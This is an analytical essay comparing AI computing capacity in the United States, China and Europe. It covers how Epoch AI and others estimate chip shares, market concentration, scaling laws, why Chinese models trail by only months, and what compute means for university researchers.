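The totals per resident include machines that most researchers cannot use. Few American scientists can apply for time on El Capitan, which belongs to a weapons laboratory. Without it, the United States would still have about 17 gigaflop/s per resident. Excluding Eni's two machines would reduce the EU's capacity proportionally more, from 7–11 gigaflop/s per resident to about 4–9. The remaining totals still include other companies' machines, so they overstate the capacity available to university researchers.

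Within the EU, figures for single countries can be misleading. Finland has about 70 gigaflop/s per resident, three times the American figure, because it hosts LUMI, one of the EU's largest supercomputers. But ten countries and the EU's supercomputing programme paid for LUMI, and Finnish scientists share it with researchers from the other countries. Denmark and Estonia have access to a good deal of computing power that is counted as their neighbours' because it is located there. Most of these distortions cancel out for the EU as a whole.

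### Effort relative to GDP

Dividing supercomputing capacity by GDP shows how large it is relative to the economy. China compares better on this measure than per person, because its GDP per resident is less than a sixth of the American level. A country at that income could hardly be expected to match the United States in computing power per person, and LineShine is a large machine for an economy of China's size.

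The result depends on how one converts Chinese GDP into dollars. The table uses market exchange rates, but economists often use purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure, China's economy is larger than the American one, and its listed capacity per unit of GDP would fall to about a third of the American figure or less. Market rates seem right for imported chips, which a Chinese buyer must pay for in dollars. The case for using them is weaker for LineShine, since its processors are Chinese and much of its cost was presumably in yuan.

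Speed per unit of GDP is also an imperfect measure of a government's effort. Spending is a better one, because some buyers get more speed for their money. JUPITER has 55% of El Capitan's speed, but its lifetime budget of about €500 million is close to El Capitan's $600 million and comes from a smaller economy. Half of that budget comes from the EU's supercomputing programme and half from Germany. It may cover running costs that the American figure leaves out.

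### When the total matters

A country's population does not affect how long it takes to train an AI model. Suppose a model needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the imaginary data centre outside Dublin runs at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Training would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, a little over nine months. The site's 25,000 H100-equivalents would give Ireland nearly five per thousand residents, and the United States would need about 1.6 million to match that ratio. But an American company with a tenth of that, about 160,000, in one well-connected cluster could train the same model in about six weeks.

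The consulting firm BCG (2026) does not adjust the 19 variables in its index for population or the size of the economy because, it argues, competition in supplying AI is "largely a function of scale". This argument is convincing for training, since a developer with too little computing power is no better off for being in a small country. It is less convincing for inference, which grows with the number of users and which an operator can spread over many sites. For inference, capacity per person gives some idea of how much AI residents could use without renting chips abroad.

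BCG's data show that the ranking changes with the divisor. At the end of 2025 the United States had at least 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, China 31 and the EU 12. That is about 147 watts per American, 27 per EU resident and 22 per Chinese resident, which moves the EU from last place to second. Per $1,000 of GDP, the United States and China are almost level at about 1.5 watts, and the EU has only a third as much. But these figures cover all kinds of data centres. BCG cites a separate estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China, so counting the wrong kind of capacity can easily distort the comparison more than the choice of divisor does.

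The compute score in BCG's index averages data-centre capacity relative to the leader's and access to advanced chips. BCG rates access at 1.0 for a country under no formal restrictions and at 0.75 or 0.5 for one under export controls. If BCG rated access at 1.0 for the EU and 0.5 for China, the EU would score about 0.62 and China about 0.56, even though China has two and a half times the EU's capacity.

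Even a region's total capacity can exaggerate what it could do on a single task, because its machines have different owners and are far apart. The EU's seven fastest supercomputers have a combined Linpack speed of 3.0 exaflop/s, compared with LineShine's 2.2. But they are spread over five countries, and a job running on one of them can use at most JUPITER's 1.0 exaflop/s.

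## Where AI computing power is, who owns it and who uses it

Nobody publishes a full inventory of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate each region's share by listing the clusters they can find, following chips through customs, or working out who bought them. Epoch AI has tried all three, and its estimates agree well for the United States but not for China.

| Method | What it counts | United States | China |
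|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of known clusters (May 2025) | Chips at sites in the country | about 75% | 15% |
| Customs and production records (2022 to 2026) | Chips that ended up in the country | 72% | about 10% |
| Sales allocated to owners (end of 2025) | Chips that the country's companies own | at least 71% | just over 5% |

The 71% covers only the five largest American hyperscalers, so the figure for all American companies is higher.

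### Lists of known clusters

Pilz and colleagues built the list behind the first row, which Epoch AI later maintained. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", and used GPT-4o to extract the machines mentioned in the resulting articles. They added entries from the TOP500, the MLPerf benchmark and GPU rental marketplaces, then looked up each machine's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. Where an owner had not reported a machine's speed, they estimated it by multiplying the number of chips by the rated speed of each.

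To be included, a machine had to be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time it started running. In March 2025, when Colossus led with 200,000 chips, this excluded any new cluster of fewer than about 2,000 H100s. The rule keeps the work manageable, but it probably understates Europe's capacity more than that of the United States, because American companies build larger clusters.

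A bigger problem is that the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. It includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, but only about 15% of the chips that the largest companies own. Its regional shares are right only if the missing clusters are distributed like the known ones. Pilz and colleagues think they broadly are, but the list may undercount both American and Chinese capacity. Google says little about where it installs its own chips (TPUs), and the list includes few of them, although Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure. China's share of world capacity could still be below the listed 15% if the list omits a larger proportion of American capacity than of Chinese.

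Outsiders cannot check the Chinese entries. To protect its sources, Epoch AI removes the names and links and rounds each value to one significant figure, which can change an entry by up to a third. Other entries are public but involve guesswork. For example, the French company Sesterce announced 500,000 GPUs at two sites with 600 megawatts between them. Epoch AI decided that the two numbers did not fit together, trusted the megawatts and entered 150,000 chips per site. (Those sites were only plans, so they do not affect the shares in the table.)

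Epoch AI has retired the list and refers readers to its customs estimates for geography and to a newer database of large AI data centres for individual sites. By July 2026 the newer database had more than 60 sites, finished or under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). They amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Only three of the top 60 are in China. Chinese sites can also be much smaller than the largest American ones. For example, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But a database of the largest sites will miss compute that a country spreads over many smaller ones.

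### Customs and production records

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips must cross at least one border before they reach a data centre. Companies have to declare this hardware to customs even if they don't publicise the cluster it is for. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records around the world and data on China's domestic production that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

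The American share is still rising. It was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the release (何, 2026).

Customs declarations give the type and value of goods but not their FLOP/s, so an analyst has to infer which chips a shipment contained and how many. Chips also travel inside servers, often through a third country where another company assembles the servers, so the analyst must avoid counting the same chips at each stop.

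Two countries sometimes record the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). An estimate based on the Malaysian records would place more than $3 billion of hardware in the wrong country. That error is large relative to China's total but small relative to the much larger US total.

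### Sales allocated to owners

The third method starts from the companies that sell chips. Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each model they have delivered, mainly from their earnings reports and industry analysts' work. It then divides the deliveries among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending figures and press reports of large purchases.

Total chip sales and each buyer's share are both uncertain, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses a Monte Carlo model. For example, the model draws a plausible total for Nvidia's sales and a plausible share for one buyer, then multiplies them. A total of 10 million H100-equivalents and a share of 20% would give that buyer 2 million. After many draws, Epoch AI reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. For the TPUs that Google owns, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5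 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including its Nvidia chips. This was roughly a quarter of the world's stock, so the total must have been around 20 million. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

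The hyperscalers' 71% is close to the 72% from customs records partly by chance. The 71% includes the hyperscalers' data centres in Ireland and elsewhere abroad, while the 72% includes chips in the United States that belong to other companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

Dates and definitions also cause some error. Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. Investors or developers own part of some data centres that Epoch AI attributes to a single technology company. The data also cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which leaves out China's smaller chip designers.

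Even so, private companies clearly dominate AI computing. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year between 2019 and 2025, compared with 1.9 for the leading public-sector machines. Over six years, that difference increases the ratio of company to public-sector performance about eightfold. A country's government usually owns very little of the AI compute that estimates attribute to the country.

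### Why China's share ranges from 5% to 18%

Part of the disagreement about China comes from the dates. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). At that rate, the past year's sales make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of everything ever sold. If a country has 15% of the stock and then gets 7% of the next year's sales, its share falls to 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 7, or about 10%, even though its own stock grows by 70%. China's 15% in May 2025 and its 10% in October 2026 could therefore both be right, though the cluster list's weak coverage makes it hard to be sure.

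The gap between 10% and 5% has more to do with smuggling. The owner estimates exclude chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, while the customs estimates try to count chips where they ended up. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies own 5% of the world's stock, or a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. Adding the central estimate for smuggled chips raises China's share to between 8 and 9%, and the full range gives about 7 to 13%. Smuggling could therefore account for most of the difference, and chips from smaller Chinese designers may explain some of the rest.

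China's share also depends on the unit.

| Source of the estimate | Unit | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and production records | Number of chips | about 18% |
| Customs and production records | Computing power | about 10% |
| Sales allocated to owners | Gigawatts | 11.5% |
| Sales allocated to owners | H100-equivalents | about 5% |

The first two rows imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

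The last two rows come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that writes scenarios about AI in Europe. Both use Epoch AI's ownership data, but they differ because Chinese-owned chips need more electricity for the same work. If China has 11.5% of the power and 5% of the computing, the rest of the world has 88.5% of the power and 95% of the computing. Chinese-owned chips then use about 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as everyone else's (11.5 ÷ 5, divided by 88.5 ÷ 95).

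Gigawatts are the right unit for planning an electricity grid, which is partly why Europe 2031 uses them. They also suit comparisons between Europe and the United States, which use the same hardware. But they overstate how much AI China can run, more than doubling its share. Epoch AI calculates power from the chips' maximum sustained draw, and says that a whole data centre typically uses about twice as much.

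H100-equivalents are better for this purpose but may slightly understate China's computing power, because they don't count memory speed. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market under the export controls, has slow arithmetic but fast memory.

The best single estimate seems to be that about 10% of AI compute is inside China. Chinese companies can use more than this, because they also rent chips abroad.

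Even by a generous estimate, China has little AI computing power compared with what American companies are now adding. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That roughly equals China's entire stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

### How concentrated AI compute is

Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares. If one country had all the world's AI compute, the index would be 100², or 10,000. Ten countries with equal shares would give 10 × 10², or 1,000. The customs shares for the United States and China give

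72² + 10² = 5,184 + 100 = 5,284

The other 18% adds almost nothing to the index if it is split among a great many countries, and 18², or 324, if a single country has it all. The true index is therefore between 5,284 and 5,608, slightly above the 5,000 that would result if two countries had half each. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For the compute added in the first half of 2026, the American share alone contributes 78², or 6,084.

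The calculation treats the United States as one owner. That is reasonable for judging what the US government could restrict, but not whether a customer has a choice of supplier. Among companies, Google has about 25% and the other four large hyperscalers together have 46%. The index for companies is therefore at least 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150. It can't exceed 2,500, the result if four companies each had 25%, because no company is larger than Google. AI compute is therefore much more concentrated by country than by company.

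The same customs shares give the United States a lead over China of 72 to 10, or about 7 to 1. Per resident, with 340 million Americans and 1.4 billion people in China, the lead is

(72 ÷ 0.34) ÷ (10 ÷ 1.4) ≈ 30 to 1

The estimated American lead over China on the June 2026 TOP500 was only 3 to 1 in total and 12 to 1 per resident, so the gap in AI compute is more than twice as wide as the gap in listed supercomputing. The gap is wider still by ownership, as the five hyperscalers have about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips. If China's true share were 13%, near the top of the range that allows for smuggling, the American lead by location would still be between 5 and 6 to 1.

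### Europe's share, and how much of it is European

Europe 2031 puts Europe's current share at roughly 5%, compared with the 6 to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. It also keeps a database of European AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. The Dublin site, at 14 megawatts or more, would qualify. The database may omit some unannounced sites and AI chips inside ordinary data centres, and it may include projects that will never be finished.

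The 5% is more an assumption than a measurement, and it may be too high. By the project's other estimates, Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year and was growing about 2.2-fold annually, which would bring it to about 66 gigawatts by the end. Europe's share would then be 3%.

"Europe" here includes Norway and the United Kingdom. Estimates of AI compute usually cover Europe as a whole, so the EU's share has to be inferred. It must be below the European figure, and perhaps well below, because much of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries and Norway is outside the EU. If Europe has 5% of the world's AI compute, and Norway and the United Kingdom have between a fifth and two-fifths of that, the EU has 3 to 4%, but this split is a guess. The customs shares give a firmer but much higher upper limit of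 18%, which is the combined share of all countries other than the United States and China.

Europe probably has slightly more AI computing power per resident than China. Its 5% share, spread over about 520 million people in the EU, Norway and the United Kingdom, comes to about 1% per 100 million people, compared with 0.7% in China and 21% in the United States. The European figure comes from a different method, so the order of Europe and China is uncertain, but the United States is clearly ahead of both.

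All these figures count the chips in Europe, including those owned by American companies. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford, distinguish three levels of what they call compute sovereignty: where the data centre is, which country its cloud provider comes from, and which country's companies supply the AI chips. A region that does well at one level can still do badly at another.

| Site | Location | Owner | Designer of the AI chips |
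|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary Dublin site | EU | American | American |
| JUPITER | EU | European, public | American |
| Colossus 2 | United States | American | American |
| Horinger | China | Chinese | Chinese |

If the US government ordered the Dublin site's owner to stop serving a particular customer, the owner would have to choose between obeying American law and honouring its contract. JUPITER's operators don't face that choice, but they would still need Nvidia for replacement chips.

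Local ownership therefore protects access to existing chips better than the ability to replace them. Foreign ownership, by contrast, benefits the American government. Richardson and colleagues point out that data-centre operators give it some influence over chips already abroad, which export controls on new shipments do not.

It is not clear how much of Europe's AI compute American companies control. In Richardson and colleagues' data, they operate 48%, by value, of the projects outside the United States. If the proportion were the same in Europe, and Europe had 5% of the world's compute, non-American companies and governments would control compute in Europe equal to about 2.6% of the world total. The real proportion in Europe could be quite different, because the 48% covers projects everywhere outside the United States and includes planned sites.

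European companies also own computing power in the United States. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, announced a 300-megawatt data centre in New Jersey, and Epoch AI lists it under the United States. It would count towards Europe's total only if compute were counted by owner rather than by location.

The Oxford researchers have also surveyed which countries have GPUs in public clouds, where any customer can rent them. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises such a census. Countries in the "Compute North" have enough infrastructure to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" can mainly run finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful capacity. The categories depend on where data centres are located, so a country could belong to the North even if American companies owned all of its data centres. A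 census of public clouds also leaves out clusters that companies build for their own use, such as Colossus.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major specialised AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. Companies that own chips also rent from one another. Meta has signed cloud contracts with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and passes it on to its own customers.

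Ownership data assign all rented chips to the cloud company, so Epoch AI has a separate dataset on who uses the chips. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the dataset estimates how much compute the leading developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns the hardware.

Each dataset would count the Dublin site differently. Its 25,000 H100-equivalents would count as Irish in the customs estimates and as the American cloud company's in the ownership data. Half of them would count towards the San Francisco developer's use, if the developer is large enough for Epoch AI to track. None of the datasets would count the German carmaker's half under Germany. Carmakers, hospitals and universities that rent AI chips are hard to trace by country, so estimates of Europe's share measure its data centres better than they measure its companies' use of AI.

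The hyperscalers rent out some of their chips, use some to develop their own models, and use others for products such as search and advertising. They do not publish the figures, so Epoch AI cannot tell which use is the largest. Meta and Google run large models that choose which advertisements and posts people see, and both credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses. An unknown part of the American 72% is therefore used to select advertisements, not to train or run the most capable models.

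## Why computing power is treated as a strategic asset

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China and perhaps twenty times as much as the EU. Governments care about these ratios because of roughly the following argument.

1. A developer that spends more compute on training gets a better model.
2. Compute also limits how many people the developer can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run.
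3. Chips are scarce and new factories take years to build, so a country that is behind cannot quickly buy its way level.
4. The country with the largest share of compute will therefore keep a lead in AI and, through AI, in research, industry and defence.

The evidence for the first three claims is fairly good. It is weaker for the fourth, because the best Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones while using a fraction of the compute.

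### What training compute buys

The link between compute and better models rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They measure a model by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. In a version that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, loss falls with training compute C roughly as

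L ≈ E + k × C^(−0.15)

Here k is a constant and E is the loss that no model can eliminate, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above E, and another tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left. Returns diminish predictably, which is why companies have been willing to spend billions of dollars on a single cluster.

The compute itself depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

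C ≈ 6ND

For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so making a prediction costs about 2N operations. Learning from the error costs about 4N more, because the program must work out how the error depends on every parameter and also on the inputs to every layer, so that it can pass the correction back. (Some models send each token through only part of the network, and N then counts only the parameters that the token uses.)

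Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the B300 at 2,500 trillion. The times below again assume that chips reach 40% of their rated speed.

| Cluster | Operations per second | Training time |
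|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 105 days |
| 10,000 B300s (the imaginary Dublin site) | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 42 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10.5 days |

In the time the owner of the smallest cluster takes to train one model, the owner of the largest could train ten, or one with ten times the compute.

The best public record of loss at a leading developer, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, fits poorly with the idea of steady returns to compute. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stages of training, most importantly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes.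 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, explains that loss does not capture that stage. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

GPT-5 used less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to the large returns developers were getting from reinforcement learning while it was still a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI expected later models to need more compute again, because the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing much faster than the compute used for the rest of training. More compute improves a model if nothing else changes, but for about two years OpenAI gained more by changing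 its training method.

### Users, experiments and scarce chips

A model continues to use compute after it is trained. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, a third of the number needed to train on one, so the model in the example would have to generate 45 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. At a thousand tokens a day for each of a billion people, that would take 45 days.

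Companies that run short of computing power can set stricter usage limits, raise prices, do less research, use smaller models or offer a worse product, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Anthropic, for example, tightened its limits on Claude at peak hours. The paper is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls on chip exports.

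Research needs compute because researchers must run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With equal labour, a developer with a seventh of its rival's research compute would progress at about 42% of the rival's speed. It would need nearly five times the rival's labour to keep up. The model's exponents are uncertain, but it illustrates how extra labour can make up for missing chips.

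AI systems now supply some of that labour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR found no bottleneck so far. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of research and that compute has not yet limited it, though he thinks it still might.

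Tadepalli is less sure that AI labour caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive, and AI's share of the speed-up falls from 80% to less than half when he accounts for this. If he is right, Anthropic's experience is weak evidence about what a developer with plenty of AI researchers and few chips could achieve. But he infers the extra compute largely from Anthropic's incentives, so the disagreement will last until the company publishes more about its chips.

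Chips are scarce for now. CNAS reports that in November 2025 the head of TSMC said demand was about three times what the company could make. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and customers had booked the whole output of one planned Arizona plant before construction began. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago, although computing hardware normally gets cheaper with age.

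It is less clear how long the shortage will last. Electricity was the tighter limit in 2024 and 2025. TSMC expects supply to meet demand in 2027, but the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers have often overbuilt after a shortage, and a glut would help whoever was behind.

Compute is also unusual as a strategic reserve because it cannot be stored. Any hour a chip sits idle is lost. At recent growth rates, a country that stopped buying chips would lose more than half of its share of the world's compute within a year. A lead in compute therefore depends much more on continued access to new chips than on the chips a country already has.

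### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary widely. The ones below come from these sources:

- Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.
- *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) summarises research by Bloomberg Intelligence.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) comes from a Chinese state newspaper.
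- Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, covers tests by the British and American governments.
- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is by the UK AI Security Institute.

| 2026 | What the tests cover | Chinese lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | General ability | 4 points | Huxiu |
| June | General ability | 6% | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
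| July | Hacking, one Chinese model | 32.2% against 76.2% | Shen |
| July | Hacking, open-weight models | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October | General ability | about 3% | China Daily |
| December | General ability | 18 points | Huxiu |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. AISI compares such models with the best closed ones, regardless of where either were developed, so its estimate does not directly measure the gap between the United States and China. It is still a reasonable proxy, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

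The 3% and 18-point gaps come from different tests, and the gap is smaller on an easy test because every good model scores highly. Artificial Analysis has also made its index harder. Huxiu says that 60% of the weight now falls on unpublished questions, which developers cannot prepare for, and 55% on complex tasks for AI agents. The change exposed weaknesses of Chinese models in scientific research and software engineering, so some of the increase in the gap since January reflects the new test. Much of it also comes from new models. In little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now has 65 points and the leading Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, has 47. American companies hold all of the top ten places, ahead of every Chinese and EU model.

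Claims made at a model's release deserve some suspicion. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and called it comparable to the best American models (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations). Analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks" (Shen, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Within days, official hacking tests put it far behind. In one of the benchmarks, a model has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

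Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. Released in October, it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June on three of AISI's simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. That is a lag of about four months, or five if measured by the release of the parameters. AISI says the gap has been roughly four to seven months since July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The true lag is probably somewhat longer, because American companies have stronger models they have not released.

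When progress speeds up, a lag can stay the same in months while the gap in ability grows. If progress has doubled in speed, a model six months behind today is as far behind in ability as a model a year behind was before. AISI could therefore be right that the lag is steady, and Huxiu that the gap is widening.

### Why the lag is so short

A rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers should be much further behind than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* brings together three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, and all three imply that this compute halves every six to eight months. A factor of seven is about 2.8 halvings, so a country with a seventh of the compute would need 17 to 22 months of such progress to match its rival's current model. If its own stock of chips also grew by 70% a year, it would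 still need 12 to 15 months. The gap between individual companies can be larger. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, at least 36 times as much compute as China's DeepSeek. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek should be two and a half to three and a half years behind if only methods improved.

American companies use some of that compute to serve users and select advertisements, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. Chinese companies have users too, and Blablová and Rahman describe a national supply split among dozens of developers.

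Another reason is that better methods spread. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Everything they tested was public, so a developer in Hangzhou could have had those gains as easily as one in San Francisco. The newest methods at leading companies are secret, but some presumably leak as researchers publish or change jobs.

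Distillation is a more direct way to catch up. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which avoids much of the trial and error that produced the stronger model. Huxiu lists American measures against distillation, along with the ban on hardware, among the reasons for China's present difficulties. This suggests distillation has helped Chinese developers, though nobody outside the companies knows how much. A developer that relies on distillation can follow a rival closely but will struggle to overtake it, and its progress depends partly on the rival's chips.

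Open weights spread the results of training further. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's parameters, other companies in China and Europe could build on the model without paying to train one. But they still needed chips to run it. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, so it takes ten B300 chips just to hold them in memory.

Talent is the hardest explanation to test. The Bloomberg Intelligence analysts describe Chinese companies as leaner and more efficient, while American ones rely on plentiful Nvidia chips. Good researchers could well be the reason, but efficient methods can also come from elsewhere. The efficiency also doesn't always lead to lower prices. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scores 42 points on the Artificial Analysis index at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at $1.01.

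The short lag of Chinese models is good evidence that a sevenfold lead in compute does not produce a correspondingly long lead in models. It is weaker evidence that compute matters little, because Chinese developers benefit from discoveries that others made with much more compute. The lag alone does not show how far export controls caused it.

### Efficiency and the value of hardware

Some people conclude that better methods make hardware less valuable, while others conclude the opposite. On the first view, if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, then in two years 10,000 H100s could train the example model in 13 days instead of the 105 they need now. Training it on 100,000 H100s today takes nearly as long, so a tenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of only about two years in reaching a given capability.

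The opposite view is that better methods multiply the value of the hardware a company already has. A company with seven times as many chips can use the same discovery on all of them and stay seven times ahead, and may even extend its lead. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which efficiency gains grew as models used more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Patel and Han's results would fit this pattern. Their two gains multiply to a 44-fold improvement over six years in small models, or about 1.9 times a year, while estimates for larger models are around three times a year. The methods differ too much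 for this comparison to be more than weak evidence.

OpenAI's loss figures are a recent and disputed example. Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. If compute had grown steadily, the decline should have slowed, because each tenfold increase removes less loss than the one before. Under the scaling law above, a company that had been doubling its training compute every year would have to increase it almost 140-fold a year to produce this change through compute alone.

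Better methods are an obvious explanation for the jump. In a personal comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee called gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw thinks that publicly known events explain most of the jump. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and could finally make good use of a large supply of chips. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement itself produced the shape of the curve, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. The chart plots loss against date, not compute, so it can't show which explanation is right.

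If gw is right, the episode supports the second view of efficiency, because only a company with the chips to exploit the repair could gain so much from it. CNAS makes a similar point about the whole market, where demand for chips has kept rising as models have become more efficient.

Which view matters more depends on the government's goal. A government that worries about a particular capability, such as an AI that can break into company networks, should expect others to reach it with fewer chips each year. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of rivals has reason to value hardware more as methods improve.

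### University researchers

The same argument applies within a country, where universities have far less compute than companies. The National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power, received $30 million to continue through the 2026 fiscal year. CNAS compares that with the roughly $690 billion that the largest cloud companies plan to invest, or about $23,000 for every public dollar. At the H100's original retail price of $44,000, the $30 million would buy about 680 chips and leave nothing for a building or electricity. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on those chips would take more than four years.

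European researchers can apply for time on public machines such as JUPITER. If JUPITER could train a model at the speed it reached on the HPL-MxP benchmark, it would need about 53 days for the same job, and hundreds of research groups would have to stop work in the meantime.

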